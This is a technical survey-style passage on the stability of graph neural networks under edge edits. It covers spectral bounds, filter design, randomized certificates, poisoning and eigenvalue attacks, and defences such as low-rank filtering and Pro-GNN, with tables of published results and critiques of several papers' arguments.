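average of |Ex|² = Σ over edits u–v (M_uu + M_vv) + 2 Σ over pairs u–v, u–v' of s_uv s_uv' M_vv'.

Pairs of edge changes contribute only if the edges share a node. Suppose every node has the value 1 and we add two edges. If the edges share no node, the output changes by 1 at each of four nodes, and the squared changes add up to 4. If both edges start at u, the output changes by 2 at u and by 1 at each of its two new neighbours, so the squared changes add up to 6. If we instead add one edge at u and delete another, the changes at u cancel and the sum is 2.

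Whether two edits reinforce each other depends on the features. If v and v' tend to have values of the same sign, two additions or two deletions at u reinforce each other. If their values tend to have opposite signs, an addition reinforces a deletion. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain an older attack that deletes edges within communities and adds edges between them. When features are similar within communities and opposite between them, all the attack's edits at a given node push its value in the same direction.

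For P = L, a single edit contributes 2G(u, v), where G(u, v) is the average of (x_u − x_v)². Two edits that share u add

s_uv s_uv' · (G(u, v) + G(u, v') − G(v, v')).

Zhang and colleagues argue that the bracket is never negative and that edits of the same type therefore always reinforce each other under the Laplacian. They treat G as a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but G is a squared distance and need not obey it. For example, if u has the value 0 and gains edges to nodes with values 1 and −1, the two changes at u cancel, and the bracket is 1 + 1 − 4 = −2.

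An attack based on the average formula looks for the edits that cause the largest average change. It lets each possible edit take any value between 0 and 1, improves these values by gradient steps within a fixed budget, and then makes the edits with the highest values. It needs the features and the graph, but no labels or trained weights.

### A test of normalisation

Zhang and colleagues applied this attack to trained two-layer networks and compared it with two others. One picks random pairs of nodes, adding an edge if the pair has none and removing it if there is one. The other uses the same gradient method to maximise ‖P − P'‖, the worst-case change. They tested a GCN, an SGC (which uses the GCN's matrix but has no activations between propagation steps) and a simplified GIN with one weight matrix per layer. The simplified GIN differs from the GCN mainly in that its propagation matrix is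 unnormalised, so comparing the two is close to a controlled test of normalisation. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten trained networks.

| Dataset | Edits | GCN | SGC | Simplified GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | none | 80.06 | 80.33 | 74.92 |
| Cora | random | 78.30 | 78.12 | 71.75 |
| Cora | largest worst-case change | 78.47 | 78.30 | 73.76 |
| Cora | largest average change | 77.88 | 77.49 | 56.67 |
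| ENZYMES | none | 56.33 | 54.75 | 56.75 |
| ENZYMES | random | 49.58 | 45.50 | 45.83 |
| ENZYMES | largest worst-case change | 52.58 | 48.75 | 39.75 |
| ENZYMES | largest average change | 44.25 | 40.75 | 36.75 |
| MUTAG | none | 70.00 | 68.95 | 82.89 |
| MUTAG | random | 73.16 | 72.89 | 70.53 |
| MUTAG | largest worst-case change | 69.21 | 68.16 | 76.32 |
| MUTAG | largest average change | 42.89 | 41.58 | 76.58 |

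The edits with the largest average change were the most harmful in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Edits chosen to maximise ‖P − P'‖ did less damage than random edits in six of the nine.

Normalisation appears to help on two of the three datasets. Under the strongest attack on Cora, the GCN lost 2.2 points and the simplified GIN 18.3. On ENZYMES, the losses were 12.1 and 20.0 points. On MUTAG, however, the GCN lost 27.1 points and the simplified GIN 6.3. GINs with three-layer networks in place of the single weight matrix behaved similarly to the simplified GIN, losing 16.6 points on Cora and 5.0 on MUTAG.

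The sizes of the edits may partly explain this. Normalisation limits the total effect of many edits, because ‖P − P'‖ cannot exceed 2 for a GCN. Changes to the adjacency matrix A have no such limit. An attacker could use 990 of the 1,000 edits allowed on Cora to connect 45 unconnected nodes to one another, which would change A by a spectral norm of 44. An unnormalised network also passes the large sums that form at these nodes to all their neighbours in the next layer.

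Normalisation can increase the relative change in the propagation matrix when there are only a few edits among low-degree nodes. On a ring, where every node has degree 2, removing one edge changes A + I by a third of its spectral norm but the GCN matrix by about half of its own. Atoms in MUTAG molecules have few bonds, so most edits to those graphs involve low-degree nodes.

The MUTAG result is also less reliable than the others. The test set has about 38 molecules, so each accounts for 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. About two-thirds of MUTAG's molecules belong to one class, so the GCN's 70 per cent was hardly better than always predicting that class. Random edits raised the GCN's accuracy. They also harmed the simplified GIN more than either targeted attack did, so 76.58 per cent is not its worst case.

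The number of edits on MUTAG is unclear too. Zhang and colleagues give the budget as 5 per cent of the edges in one place and 5 per cent of n² in another, where n is the number of nodes. For a molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds, the first budget allows one edit and the second allows 16. Adding 16 bonds would nearly double the average degree, which is not a small perturbation. On Cora, the 1,000 edits equal 18 per cent of the number of links. Random edits there almost always add links, because only about one in 700 pairs of papers is linked.

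### Comparing changes in embeddings

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the attacks moved the embeddings. On Cora, the lengths of the changes were:

| Edits | GCN | Simplified GIN |
|---|---|---|
| random | 93 | 974 |
| largest worst-case change | 97 | 16,901 |
| largest average change | 106 | 43,565 |

In the last row, the simplified GIN's embeddings moved about 400 times as far as the GCN's, but it lost only about eight times as much accuracy. On MUTAG, the same attack moved the simplified GIN's embeddings 31 times as far as the GCN's, but the simplified GIN lost much less accuracy.

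These lengths are not comparable between models because each model has its own scale, an objection that also applies to the feature bound. Multiplying the embeddings by ten and dividing the final classifier's weights by ten makes every change ten times as long but alters no prediction.

Even within one model, edits that move the embeddings further can reduce accuracy less. On Cora, the worst-case edits moved the simplified GIN's embeddings 17 times as far as random edits did, but reduced accuracy by only 1.2 points, compared with 3.2 for random edits. This is probably because a few nodes can account for most of the total distance. One node moving by 1,000 produces a total Euclidean length of 1,000 but can change only one prediction, while 1,000 nodes moving by 10 each produce a length of only 316 but can change up to 1,000 predictions.

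Dividing the change in the embeddings by their original length removes the effect of overall scale. The resulting ratio does not measure how many nodes moved or whether they moved toward a decision boundary.

### Graphs with positive and negative edges

*Stability Analysis of Signed Graphs under Structural Perturbations* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) applies this relative measure to networks whose edges can represent friendship or hostility. These edges have entries of 1 and −1 in the adjacency matrix, and an edit can add an edge, delete it or reverse its sign. Reversing a sign changes the entry by 2, so its own contribution to the average squared change is 4(M_uu + M_vv), four times that of an addition or deletion between the same nodes. Pairs of edits that share a node reinforce or cancel each other by the same rule as before, with the changes in the entries replacing s.

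The signed Laplacian has the number of edges at each node on its diagonal, whatever their signs. Reversing an edge's sign leaves the diagonal unchanged, so it has the same effect as under the adjacency matrix. A reversal can therefore change the output far more than a deletion. Deleting a positive edge between two nodes of equal value does not change the output, as with the ordinary Laplacian, but making that edge negative changes the output by 2 at each node if both values are 1.

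Zhang and Zhang used the formulas to choose edits to 5 per cent of the edges in a synthetic graph, a network of Highland tribes and a Bitcoin network. The table gives the change in the embeddings relative to their original length, for the signed adjacency matrix.

| Edits | Synthetic | Highland tribes | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.195 | 0.221 | 0.194 |
| at high-degree nodes | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.061 |
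| chosen by the formula | 0.357 | 0.330 | 0.303 |

Choosing high-degree nodes was less effective than choosing nodes at random. With an unnormalised matrix, a single edit's contribution depends on the features of the two nodes at its ends, not their degrees, so a high degree alone does not make an edit more effective.

The effect on predictions was small. Zhang and Zhang used AUC, where chance is 0.5, to score predictions of the signs of held-out edges. The chosen edits changed the AUC by 0.032 on the synthetic graph, 0.032 on the tribes and 0.013 on Bitcoin, more than the edits chosen by any other method. But on the first two graphs, the standard deviations (0.047 and 0.068) were larger than the changes. The evidence that the formula finds edits that move embeddings is therefore much stronger than the evidence that those edits damage predictions.

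## Filter shape and tolerance of graph perturbations

The edge bounds above treat each layer as a single multiplication by P. Some networks, such as ChebNet, instead apply a polynomial of P in every layer. The polynomial's slope and its largest value both affect how much the output of such a layer changes when the graph changes.

### Frequency response

A graph filter is a polynomial of the propagation matrix:

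h(P) = a_0 I + a_1 P + a_2 P² + … + a_r P^r

If P is symmetric, h(P) rescales each eigenvector of P by h(λ) = a_0 + a_1 λ + … + a_r λ^r, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The function h is the filter's frequency response. Training sets its coefficients, while the graph determines the eigenvalues at which h is evaluated, so an edit to the graph moves those eigenvalues.

The spectral norm of h(P) is the largest |h(λ)| at any eigenvalue of P, so it does not limit the slope of h. For example, if two nodes are joined by an edge of weight 1 and P = A, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The filters h(λ) = λ and h(λ) = T_10(λ), the tenth Chebyshev polynomial, both have a spectral norm of 1 on this graph, but their slopes at λ = 1 are 1 and 100. If the edge weight drops to 0.95, the eigenvalues become 0.95 and −0.95, and the first filter changes by 0.05 in spectral norm. The second changes by 2.00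 because T_10(±0.95) is −0.999, and it now reverses the sign of every input.

Depth has a similar effect. Without activations, K propagation steps have the response λ^K, whose slope at λ = 1 is K. This slope is the factor K in the layerwise edge bound for a GCN.

### Scaling every edge weight

Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, built a theory of robustness on the slope of h. Their first theorem assumes that the slope never exceeds a constant C. Let ε be the spectral norm of P' − P, after relabelling the nodes of the new graph to match the old one as closely as possible. Then

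‖h(P') − h(P)‖ ≤ C(1 + δ√n)ε + O(ε²).

Here δ measures how far the eigenvectors of P' − P are from those of P. It is 0 if they coincide and at most 8.

This theorem is less helpful when errors are proportional to the edge weights. If every weight is 1 per cent too high, the eigenvectors stay the same and each eigenvalue λ becomes 1.01λ. In Cora, the best-connected paper has 168 neighbours, so the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian is at least 169. An eigenvalue of 169 moves by 1.69, while one of 0.5 moves by 0.005. A filter with the response exp(−(λ − 169)²), which passes a narrow band around 169, drops from 1 to 0.06 at the shifted eigenvalue, whereas the response of the same filter centred on 0.5 hardly changes when 0.5 shifts to 0.505.

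In general, scaling all weights by 1 + ε changes the response by about ελh'(λ). A filter tolerates this if |λh'(λ)| is bounded, so it must be nearly flat where λ is large but can be steep near zero. The largest value of |λh'(λ)| is about 146 for the band at 169 and 1.1 for the band at 0.5. Gama and colleagues use a slightly stronger condition, called integral Lipschitz, which applies to every pair of eigenvalues:

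|h(λ) − h(μ)| ≤ 2C · |λ − μ| / |λ + μ|.

For one ordinary propagation step, h(λ) = λ, and C is again the largest absolute eigenvalue. The two slope conditions nearly coincide for normalised matrices. Their eigenvalues are at most 2 in absolute value, so |λh'(λ)| is at most twice the steepest slope. The new condition therefore matters most for higher-order filters on unnormalised matrices. Only constant polynomials satisfy it for all λ, so in practice C depends on the range of the eigenvalues.

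### The theorem for relative perturbations

The relative perturbation model generalises uniform scaling:

P' = P + EP + PE.

Scaling by 1 + ε corresponds to E = (ε/2)I. If E is diagonal with entries e_i, the weight of the edge between i and j is multiplied by 1 + e_i + e_j, so heavy edges can change by more than light ones. For ‖E‖ ≤ ε, Gama and colleagues prove that

‖h(P') − h(P)‖ ≤ 2C(1 + δ√n)ε + O(ε²).

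The reason for the sum λ + μ in their condition appears when we write the change in terms of the eigenvectors of P. To first order, its entry in row i and column j is

(h(λ_i) − h(λ_j)) / (λ_i − λ_j) · (λ_i + λ_j) · E_ij.

The fraction is the average slope of h between the eigenvalues λ_i and λ_j, and it becomes h'(λ_i) when i = j. The factor λ_i + λ_j comes from EP + PE. The condition limits the product of the fraction and this factor to 2C. For uniform scaling, δ is 0 and ‖E‖ is ε/2, so the bound is Cε to first order, and a filter can attain it.

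For a network with K layers and F features in each hidden layer, the bound is multiplied by K · F^(K−1), provided that no filter's response exceeds 1 in absolute value. The factor K appears because each layer contributes its own change, and F^(K−1) appears because the proof adds the outputs of F filters as if they all pointed in the same direction. Gama and colleagues describe this growth as exponential in the number of features, but it is polynomial in the number of features and exponential in the depth.

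With two layers, 64 features, C = 1, δ = 8 and a graph the size of Cora, the bound is about 107,000ε. Under the same assumptions, an input of length 1 gives an output of length at most 64, so two outputs differ by at most 128. The theorem therefore gives a tighter bound only if ε is below 0.0012.

### What a flat filter cannot separate

A filter that tolerates scaling cannot weight neighbouring high-eigenvalue patterns very differently. With C = 1, the responses at eigenvalues 100 and 101 can differ by at most 0.01, whereas those at 0.1 and 1.1 can differ by up to 1.67. The filter therefore cannot pass one high-eigenvalue pattern and block its neighbour. It can still pass both, since the filter h(λ) = 1 has C = 0 and passes everything.

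Gama and colleagues claim that activations solve this problem by moving some of the high-eigenvalue content to low eigenvalues, where a filter can be both steep and tolerant. For the Laplacian of the three-node path, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3, and the pattern with eigenvalue 3 is (1, −2, 1). Applying ReLU gives

(1, 0, 1) = ⅔(1, 1, 1) + ⅓(1, −2, 1),

so two-thirds of the squared length is now at eigenvalue 0.

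However, the transferred part may not identify the input. The sign-reversed pattern (−1, 2, −1) becomes (0, 2, 0), which also contains exactly ⅔(1, 1, 1). This happens because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so if x has only high-eigenvalue content, the two outputs have identical low-eigenvalue parts. Therefore, if a network has a single ReLU layer without biases and its filters are flat at high eigenvalues, later filters receive no low-eigenvalue difference between such a pattern and its sign reversal. Adding a bias or another layer, or replacing ReLU with tanh, can create a difference. In this example, the tanh outputs sum to 0.56 and −0.56.

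Pfrommer, Gama and Ribeiro (2020), in *Discriminability of Single-Layer Graph Neural Networks*, give conditions under which the claim holds. They require a strictly increasing activation, which excludes ReLU. If at least one filter blocks the high eigenvalues, the network separates every pair of inputs that the linear filters separate. With a second filter that passes those eigenvalues, it also separates further pairs, unless the ratio of the activation's change in output to its change in input is the same at every node. They consider this highly improbable, but for ReLU the ratio is always ½ when the inputs are x and −x.

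They tested tanh networks on predicting the signs of a filtered input, using 30 random geometric graphs with 50 nodes each and penalising large integral Lipschitz constants during training. The network and the linear filters did about equally well on low-eigenvalue inputs and inputs from the whole spectrum. On high-eigenvalue inputs, the linear filters' error rose by 57 per cent, while the network's hardly changed. This supports the claim about discrimination, but the experiment did not perturb the graphs, so it does not show that the same networks were robust.

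Gama and colleagues perturbed the graph in a film-recommendation task. The nodes were 1,582 films, the edges reflected correlations between their ratings, and the models predicted a user's rating of *Star Wars*. A linear filter, a ReLU network and a ReLU network with a penalty on |λh'(λ)| had errors of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.83 on the five-point scale, so the activation did not visibly improve accuracy on this task.

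When they re-estimated the graph from fewer ratings, the penalised layer's output changed about a tenth as much as the unpenalised one's. The scale effect described earlier may explain part of this difference, because the penalty favours smaller filters and larger readout weights can compensate for them. In another test, the penalised network's prediction error also changed least as the perturbation grew, which the scale effect cannot explain. But those perturbations were close to uniform scaling, the case that suits the penalty best.

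### Real edge edits

Gama and colleagues prefer the relative model because it changes weakly connected parts of the graph less than strongly connected ones. This suits a graph whose weights come from noisy measurements. Zhang and Zhang instead add or delete unweighted edges, which is an absolute change to A and has the same size wherever the edge lies. Gama and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks and focus on estimation errors and graphs that change over time.

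For the Laplacian, we can calculate the relative size of an edit. Let b be 1 at node u, −1 at node v and 0 elsewhere. Adding the edge u–v changes L by bbᵀ. In terms of the eigenvectors v_i of L, solving the relative model for E gives

E_ij = (b·v_i)(b·v_j) / (λ_i + λ_j).

The eigenvalues of E are non-negative and sum to half the effective resistance between u and v, with each edge treated as a one-ohm resistor. The norm of E is therefore at most half that resistance. Deleting an edge only reverses the sign of E.

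| Edit | ‖L' − L‖ | ‖E‖ |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an edge from a complete graph with 51 nodes | 2 | 0.02 |
| Delete an edge from a triangle | 2 | 0.33 |
| Delete the only edge between two nodes | 2 | 0.5 |
| Join the ends of a three-node path | 2 | 1 |
| Join two separate components | 2 | no such E exists |

Adding or removing an edge always has the same absolute size, but its relative size is small only if many short paths already join the two nodes. In sparse graphs, a single edit can therefore be too large for a theorem that ignores terms of order ε². The relative model cannot represent some edits at all. For example, when P = A, no matrix E describes adding an edge between the ends of the three-node path.

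### When the constants stop growing with graph size

The factor √n also appears in *Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which restates the theorem for filters with several output features. Gama and colleagues remove it from the leading term when E is within relative error ε of a multiple of the identity, which restricts the perturbation to nearly uniform scaling. Graph size remains in the second-order term, which their proof bounds by 2C√n · ε². On a graph the size of Cora, that bound exceeds the leading term 2Cε once ε is above 0.019.

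For absolute changes, measuring a matrix M by |M|, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, removes √n without this restriction. For an eigenvector u of P' with eigenvalue λ' and an eigenvector v of P with eigenvalue λ,

uᵀ(P' − P)v = (λ' − λ) uᵀv

uᵀ(h(P') − h(P))v = (h(λ') − h(λ)) uᵀv.

If the slope of h is at most C, the second number is at most C times the first in absolute value. Squaring and adding over all pairs gives

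|h(P') − h(P)| ≤ C · |P' − P|.

Adding or removing one edge in A gives |P' − P| = √2, so the filter changes by at most 1.41C on a graph of any size. For Cora with δ = 8, the earlier theorem gives a bound of 417C plus the second-order term.

If a fixed share of the edges changes and the average degree stays the same, |P' − P|² grows in proportion to n. The bound for random changes in *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks to Stochastic Perturbations* (2021) has a similar form, with the constant nαC_L², where C_L is a slope constant and α is the maximum degree or 2, depending on the matrix. But averaging over random input directions, as for single edits earlier, divides the squared change by n, so this growth occurs in the worst case but not on average.

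Another bound uses the coefficients of the filter. If P and P' both have spectral norms of at most 1, then ‖P'^k − P^k‖ is at most k‖P' − P‖, and

‖h(P') − h(P)‖ ≤ (|a_1| + 2|a_2| + … + r|a_r|) · ‖P' − P‖.

This constant does not depend on n, so one trained filter can give similar results on different large graphs of the same kind. Suppose we draw two sparse random graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, and divide each adjacency matrix by the average degree d. The spectral norm of the difference is about 2.8/√d, by a standard estimate for random matrices, when d is much larger than the logarithm of n. The norm is about 0.28 for d = 100 and 0.03 for d = 10,000. Convergence therefore requires growing degrees as well as more nodes. Citation graphs with an average degree of about four do not meet this condition, however large they are.

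### Quadratic filters

The better choice of filter can depend on the kind of perturbation, as two simple filters on the normalised Laplacian show. The eigenvalues of this Laplacian lie between 0 and 2.

| Filter | Largest value | Steepest slope | Largest absolute value of λh'(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − λ/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1 − λ/2)² | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both filters fall from 1 to 0. The quadratic one has twice the constant for absolute changes but half the constant for relative ones. It is a special case of a filter used by Yan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Convex-Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks*. For an absolute change of spectral norm ε, they prove that a filter a_0 + a_1λ + a_2λ² changes by at most

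ε(|a_1| + 4|a_2| + |a_2|ε).

For the quadratic filter in the table, this bound is 2ε plus a small term. Rewriting the filter in powers of I − L, whose spectral norm is at most 1, lowers the bound to exactly ε. Yan and colleagues' bound has no √n because it comes directly from expanding the square of the changed Laplacian.

Yan and colleagues also argue that the filter 2λ − λ² cancels the effect of an edge that an attacker adds, but their argument fits a different filter. The filter 2λ − λ² equals I − S², where S is the symmetrically normalised adjacency matrix. A false neighbour v affects node u through S in a GCN, and through S² by way of v's own neighbours. If those neighbours resemble v, the two effects are nearly equal, and Yan and colleagues conclude that subtracting S² removes the first. Because I − S² has no S term, the subtraction instead leaves an error about as large as the GCN's,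 with the opposite sign. The cancellation would work for S − S², which is λ − λ² and matches one setting of their mid-pass filter.

Yan and colleagues tested their network on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, after an attack had changed 10 per cent of the edges. Accuracy fell from 85.5 to 77.6 per cent for their network, from 82.0 to 60.6 for a GCN and from 83.8 to 71.9 for BernNet, which uses higher-order polynomials. Their network also has a channel that passes each node's own features unchanged, and it chooses the weight of every channel separately for each node. It can therefore rely less on the graph where the edges are misleading. Yan and colleagues removed individual channels only in tests on clean graphs, so the source of the robustness is unclear.

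### Generative models on graphs

Some models generate new values for the nodes of a known graph, such as activity levels for connected brain regions. They start from random values x and change them gradually as time t runs from 0 to 1. Errors in the graph affect every moment of this process and can accumulate. *Stability of Flow Models for Graph Signals* (Schmidt and Mateos, 2026) analyses models in which a trained graph network sets the direction of change. Its bound for the network contains the same factors of √n, depth and width as before. The paper proposes penalising the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to x during training.

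A second design adds a fixed graph filter to the trained network u, so that the values follow dx/dt = h(L)x + u(x), possibly with random noise. Schmidt and Mateos (2026), in *Stable Filters for Generative Modeling of Graph Signals*, run this model on the true graph and the perturbed one with the same starting values and matching noise. The gap between the runs grows at a rate of at most m times its current size, plus a new error proportional to ε. At t = 1, the distance between the two distributions of generated values is therefore at most

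((e^m − 1)/m) · (Γ_h r_h + Γ_u r_u) · ε + O(ε²).

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Γ_h and Γ_u are the perturbation constants of the filter and the network, and r_h and r_u limit the sizes of their inputs. The first factor is 1.7 for m = 1 and 29 for m = 5.

The usual filter is heat diffusion, h(λ) = −κλ, which smooths differences between neighbours. Schmidt and Mateos instead look for the polynomial with the smallest maximum of |λh'(λ)|, subject to h(λ) ≤ 0 and a smoothness requirement, λe^(2h(λ)) ≤ η. For η = 0.1 and eigenvalues up to 2, heat diffusion needs κ of at least 1.84, which gives |λh'(λ)| a maximum of 3.7.

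With no limit on the polynomial's order, we can make this maximum as small as we like by choosing a filter that drops steeply just above λ = 0 and stays almost flat afterwards. Such a filter gains tolerance by damping all patterns by similar amounts, except those at or very near zero. Schmidt and Mateos (2026), in *Stabilizing Filters for Graph Signal Generation*, replace the objective with the exact constant C from the condition on pairs of eigenvalues. That condition includes the pair 0 and 2, so C takes the drop near zero into account. For η = 0.1, h(0) is 0 and h(2) must be at most −1.5, so C cannot be below 0.75. Heat diffusion has C = 3.7, about five times this limit.

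In tests of the earlier objective, Schmidt and Mateos compared heat diffusion with filters of order two and four on a synthetic graph with 20 nodes and on one person's brain scans, which covered 360 regions. For the scans, they perturbed the graph by re-estimating its correlations from less data. Perturbations changed the generated values less with the higher-order filters than with heat diffusion. The higher-order filters also gave similar or slightly better output quality under small perturbations and clearly better quality under large ones. These tests used no random noise during generation, and the bounds greatly overestimated the observed changes.

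## Structural attacks and defences on trained networks

A bound on how far a network's scores can move guarantees that a prediction is stable only if the predicted class leads the others by enough. For a two-layer GCN on a citation graph, the spectral bound is usually too loose to guarantee that a prediction survives even one edge edit. The bound also leaves out factors that matter in experiments, where networks with the same propagation matrix, and therefore the same largest eigenvalue, can differ by almost 25 points in accuracy under attack.

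### How many edits a spectral bound can certify

As with feature changes, if an edit moves a node's score vector by δ, the lead of class c over class k changes by at most √2·|δ|, because the change δ_c − δ_k is the inner product of δ with a vector of length √2. A prediction with margin m therefore stays the same if

|δ| < m/√2.

No weaker condition would do. If the scores are 2 and 1, the change (−0.5, 0.5) has length 1/√2 and produces a tie.

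For a two-layer GCN, the earlier edge bound gives |δ| ≤ 2·‖P − P'‖·w·|X|, where w = ‖W_1‖·‖W_2‖. An edit therefore cannot change the prediction if

‖P − P'‖ < m / (2√2 · w · |X|).

On a graph the size of Cora, with a unit-length feature vector at every node, |X| is 52. If all nodes have the same degree, no score vector is longer than w, so the margin is at most √2·w. Even with this maximum margin, the condition holds only if ‖P − P'‖ is below 0.0096. Removing one edge between two nodes of degree 50 changes P by 0.020, about twice this limit. The bound can certify a single removal only if the degrees exceed about 100, and the average degree in Cora is about four.

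Most of this looseness comes from |X|, which includes the features of every node in the graph. A per-node bound does better. Let r_v be the sum of the absolute changes in row v of P. If all degrees were equal before the edit, the scores of node u change by at most

w · (r_u + Σ_v P'_uv r_v).

The term r_u is the change introduced by the second layer, and the sum is the change from the first layer. When every node has degree 2, removing one of u's edges gives a bound of 0.89w, so the prediction is safe only if its margin exceeds 89 per cent of the maximum. When every node has degree 50, a margin of 3 per cent of the maximum is enough, and a node with half the maximum margin can lose 16 of its 50 edges. These figures assume that u's neighbours are not linked to one another. Real margins are probably far below the maximum, because reaching it requires all nearby nodes to have features in the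 one direction that the weights stretch most.

The number of edits that attacks need also grows with degree. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) attacked individual nodes in Cora-ML and Citeseer. When they made as many edits as a node had neighbours, the models misclassified about the same share of nodes with one neighbour as of nodes with five. When they made twice as many, the models misclassified virtually all of the targets. The per-node bound therefore depends on degree in roughly the right way, but it cannot protect the many nodes that have only a few neighbours.

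### Certificates from random edges

A certificate is a proof that no edit within a given budget changes a prediction. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) computed certificates with sparse smoothing, which needs neither eigenvalues nor weight norms. It makes many copies of the graph, dropping each edge with probability 0.6 and adding each missing edge with probability 0.01. The network classifies the node in every copy, and the most frequent class is the prediction.

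The proof compares random copies of the original graph with those of the edited one. If an attacker adds an edge, that edge is absent from 99 per cent of the copies of the original graph and from 60 per cent of the copies of the edited graph. The probability of an outcome that does not involve the edge can therefore fall to no less than 0.6/0.99 of its original value, so a class with more than 82.5 per cent of the votes still has more than half after the edit. By the same calculation, a class needs 99.0 per cent of the votes to withstand any three additions and 95.9 per cent to withstand any five deletions. These figures ignore the sampling error from using a finite number of copies.

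Gosch and colleagues classified each node by a vote over 100,000 randomly perturbed copies of the graph. On Citeseer, the vote of an ordinary GCN was correct for 38.3 per cent of nodes without an attack. It was both correct and certified for 1.7 per cent of nodes against three edge additions and for 4.8 per cent against five edge deletions. Their best network, which had a learned filter and was trained on attacked graphs, scored 71.2, 70.7 and 70.7 per cent on the same three measures.

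The GCN's figures are low partly because the random copies differ so much from the real graph. In a version of Citeseer with 2,110 nodes, the average node keeps about 1.4 of its 3.5 real neighbours and gains about 21 false ones. The same GCN without smoothing had an accuracy of 72.0 per cent. A network that ignores edges makes the same predictions on every copy, so all its correct predictions are certifiable for any number of edits. High certified accuracy can therefore mean that a network makes little use of the graph.

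### Edits before and after training

The spectral bounds keep the weights fixed, so they apply to an attacker who edits the graph after training, which the literature calls evasion. In a poisoning attack, the edits come before training and change the weights too. If W' denotes the new weights, the total change in output is

[f(P', W') − f(P', W)] + [f(P', W) − f(P, W)].

The edge bound limits only the second bracketed term. The uniform-stability results do not limit the first, because they apply to replacing one training sample, whereas changing one edge can affect the inputs of many samples.

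Editing the training graph can greatly increase a GCN's error rate even when the test graph is unchanged. Lin, Blaser and Wang (2021), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, trained GCNs on edited versions of Cora and tested them on the original graph. With edits to 5 per cent of the edges, the strongest existing attack they tried raised the error rate from 18.4 to 42.7 per cent. All of this increase came through the learned weights, because the propagation matrix at test time was the original one. In their evasion tests, where the graph is edited only at test time, the strongest existing attack with the same budget raised the error rate only to 24.9 per cent.

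### Attacking the eigenvalues

Lin and colleagues also designed an attack that searches for the edits that most change the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, measured by √(Σ_i (λ_i − λ'_i)²). It does not need the labels or the trained weights. The table gives the error rate in per cent after evasion attacks on 5 per cent of the edges. Polblogs is a network of political blogs, and Blogcatalog is a social network.

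| Aim of the edits | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Blogcatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edits | 18.4 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 27.6 |
| random | 18.9 | 30.1 | 15.3 | 28.0 |
| fewer edges within classes, more between them | 20.5 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 32.9 |
| largest change in eigenvalues | 22.0 | 31.4 | 21.2 | 35.4 |
| largest increase in the network's loss | 23.7 | 34.9 | 16.7 | 44.1 |
| both of these increases together | 25.5 | 35.2 | 18.8 | 45.8 |

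Edits chosen to change the eigenvalues did more damage than random edits on all four datasets, but edits based on the loss did even more on three of them. Adding the eigenvalue term to the loss-based attack increased the damage in every case, by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

The largest eigenvalue of the GCN's propagation matrix cannot explain these results, because it stays at 1 whatever the attacker does. Lin and colleagues nevertheless cite Verma and Zhang's generalisation bound as support, arguing that an attacker could worsen the bound by raising the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. But the bound uses the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that the network multiplies by, so for a GCN, editing the edges leaves the bound unchanged.

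The rest of the spectrum is a better explanation, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the labels. On Cora, adding the eigenvalue term made the loss-based attack add more edges between classes and remove fewer of them. Joining separate communities changes the small eigenvalues of the Laplacian and also mixes the features of different classes. Labels are not the whole explanation, since the eigenvalue attack did 0.6 to 2.5 points more damage than the attack that removed edges within classes and added edges between them.

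A large edit can also leave all the eigenvalues unchanged. If we delete the edge 1–2 from the three-node path and add 1–3, the result is again a path, with node 3 in the middle instead of node 2. The spectral distance is therefore 0, but the GCN matrix changes by 0.60 in spectral norm. The edit changes only the eigenvectors, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge their attack does not control.

### Filtering the graph by rank

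Early defences tried to use the spectrum to remove an attacker's edits. Entezari and colleagues observed in 2020 that Nettack mostly changed the small singular values of the adjacency matrix A. Entezari's defence, as Mujkanovic and colleagues describe it, computes the singular value decomposition of A, keeps only the largest r singular values with their vectors, and gives the resulting matrix to an ordinary GCN. This filter leaves the largest eigenvalue of A unchanged, so any gain in robustness comes from changes to the rest of the spectrum.

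Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, learned a cleaner graph during training instead. Their method, Pro-GNN, starts from the edited matrix A and looks for a matrix S that minimises

|A − S|² + α·Σ|S_ij| + β·Σσ_i(S) + λ·(feature differences across edges) + γ·(training loss).

The σ_i are the singular values of S. The α term removes weak edges, the β term favours low rank, and the λ term favours edges between nodes with similar features. Each update subtracts a constant from every singular value and sets any negative results to zero. This also shrinks the largest singular value of S, but S has entries between 0 and 1, so the GCN's normalisation brings the largest eigenvalue back to 1.

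They tested both defences against a poisoning attack called Metattack. The table gives accuracy on Cora in per cent.

| Share of edges edited | 0% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.5 | 76.6 | 65.1 | 47.5 |
| GCN with low-rank filter | 80.6 | 78.4 | 66.7 | 52.1 |
| Pro-GNN without the feature term | 83.4 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 56.5 |
| Pro-GNN | 83.0 | 82.3 | 76.4 | 69.7 |

With a quarter of the edges edited, only the full Pro-GNN exceeded the 62.1 per cent accuracy of a network that ignored the graph. The main benefit came from the feature term, which checks whether linked papers use similar words and accounted for 13 points of accuracy. It made little difference under lighter attacks. When Jin and colleagues tested each term alone on Cora and Citeseer, the low-rank term gave the best results.

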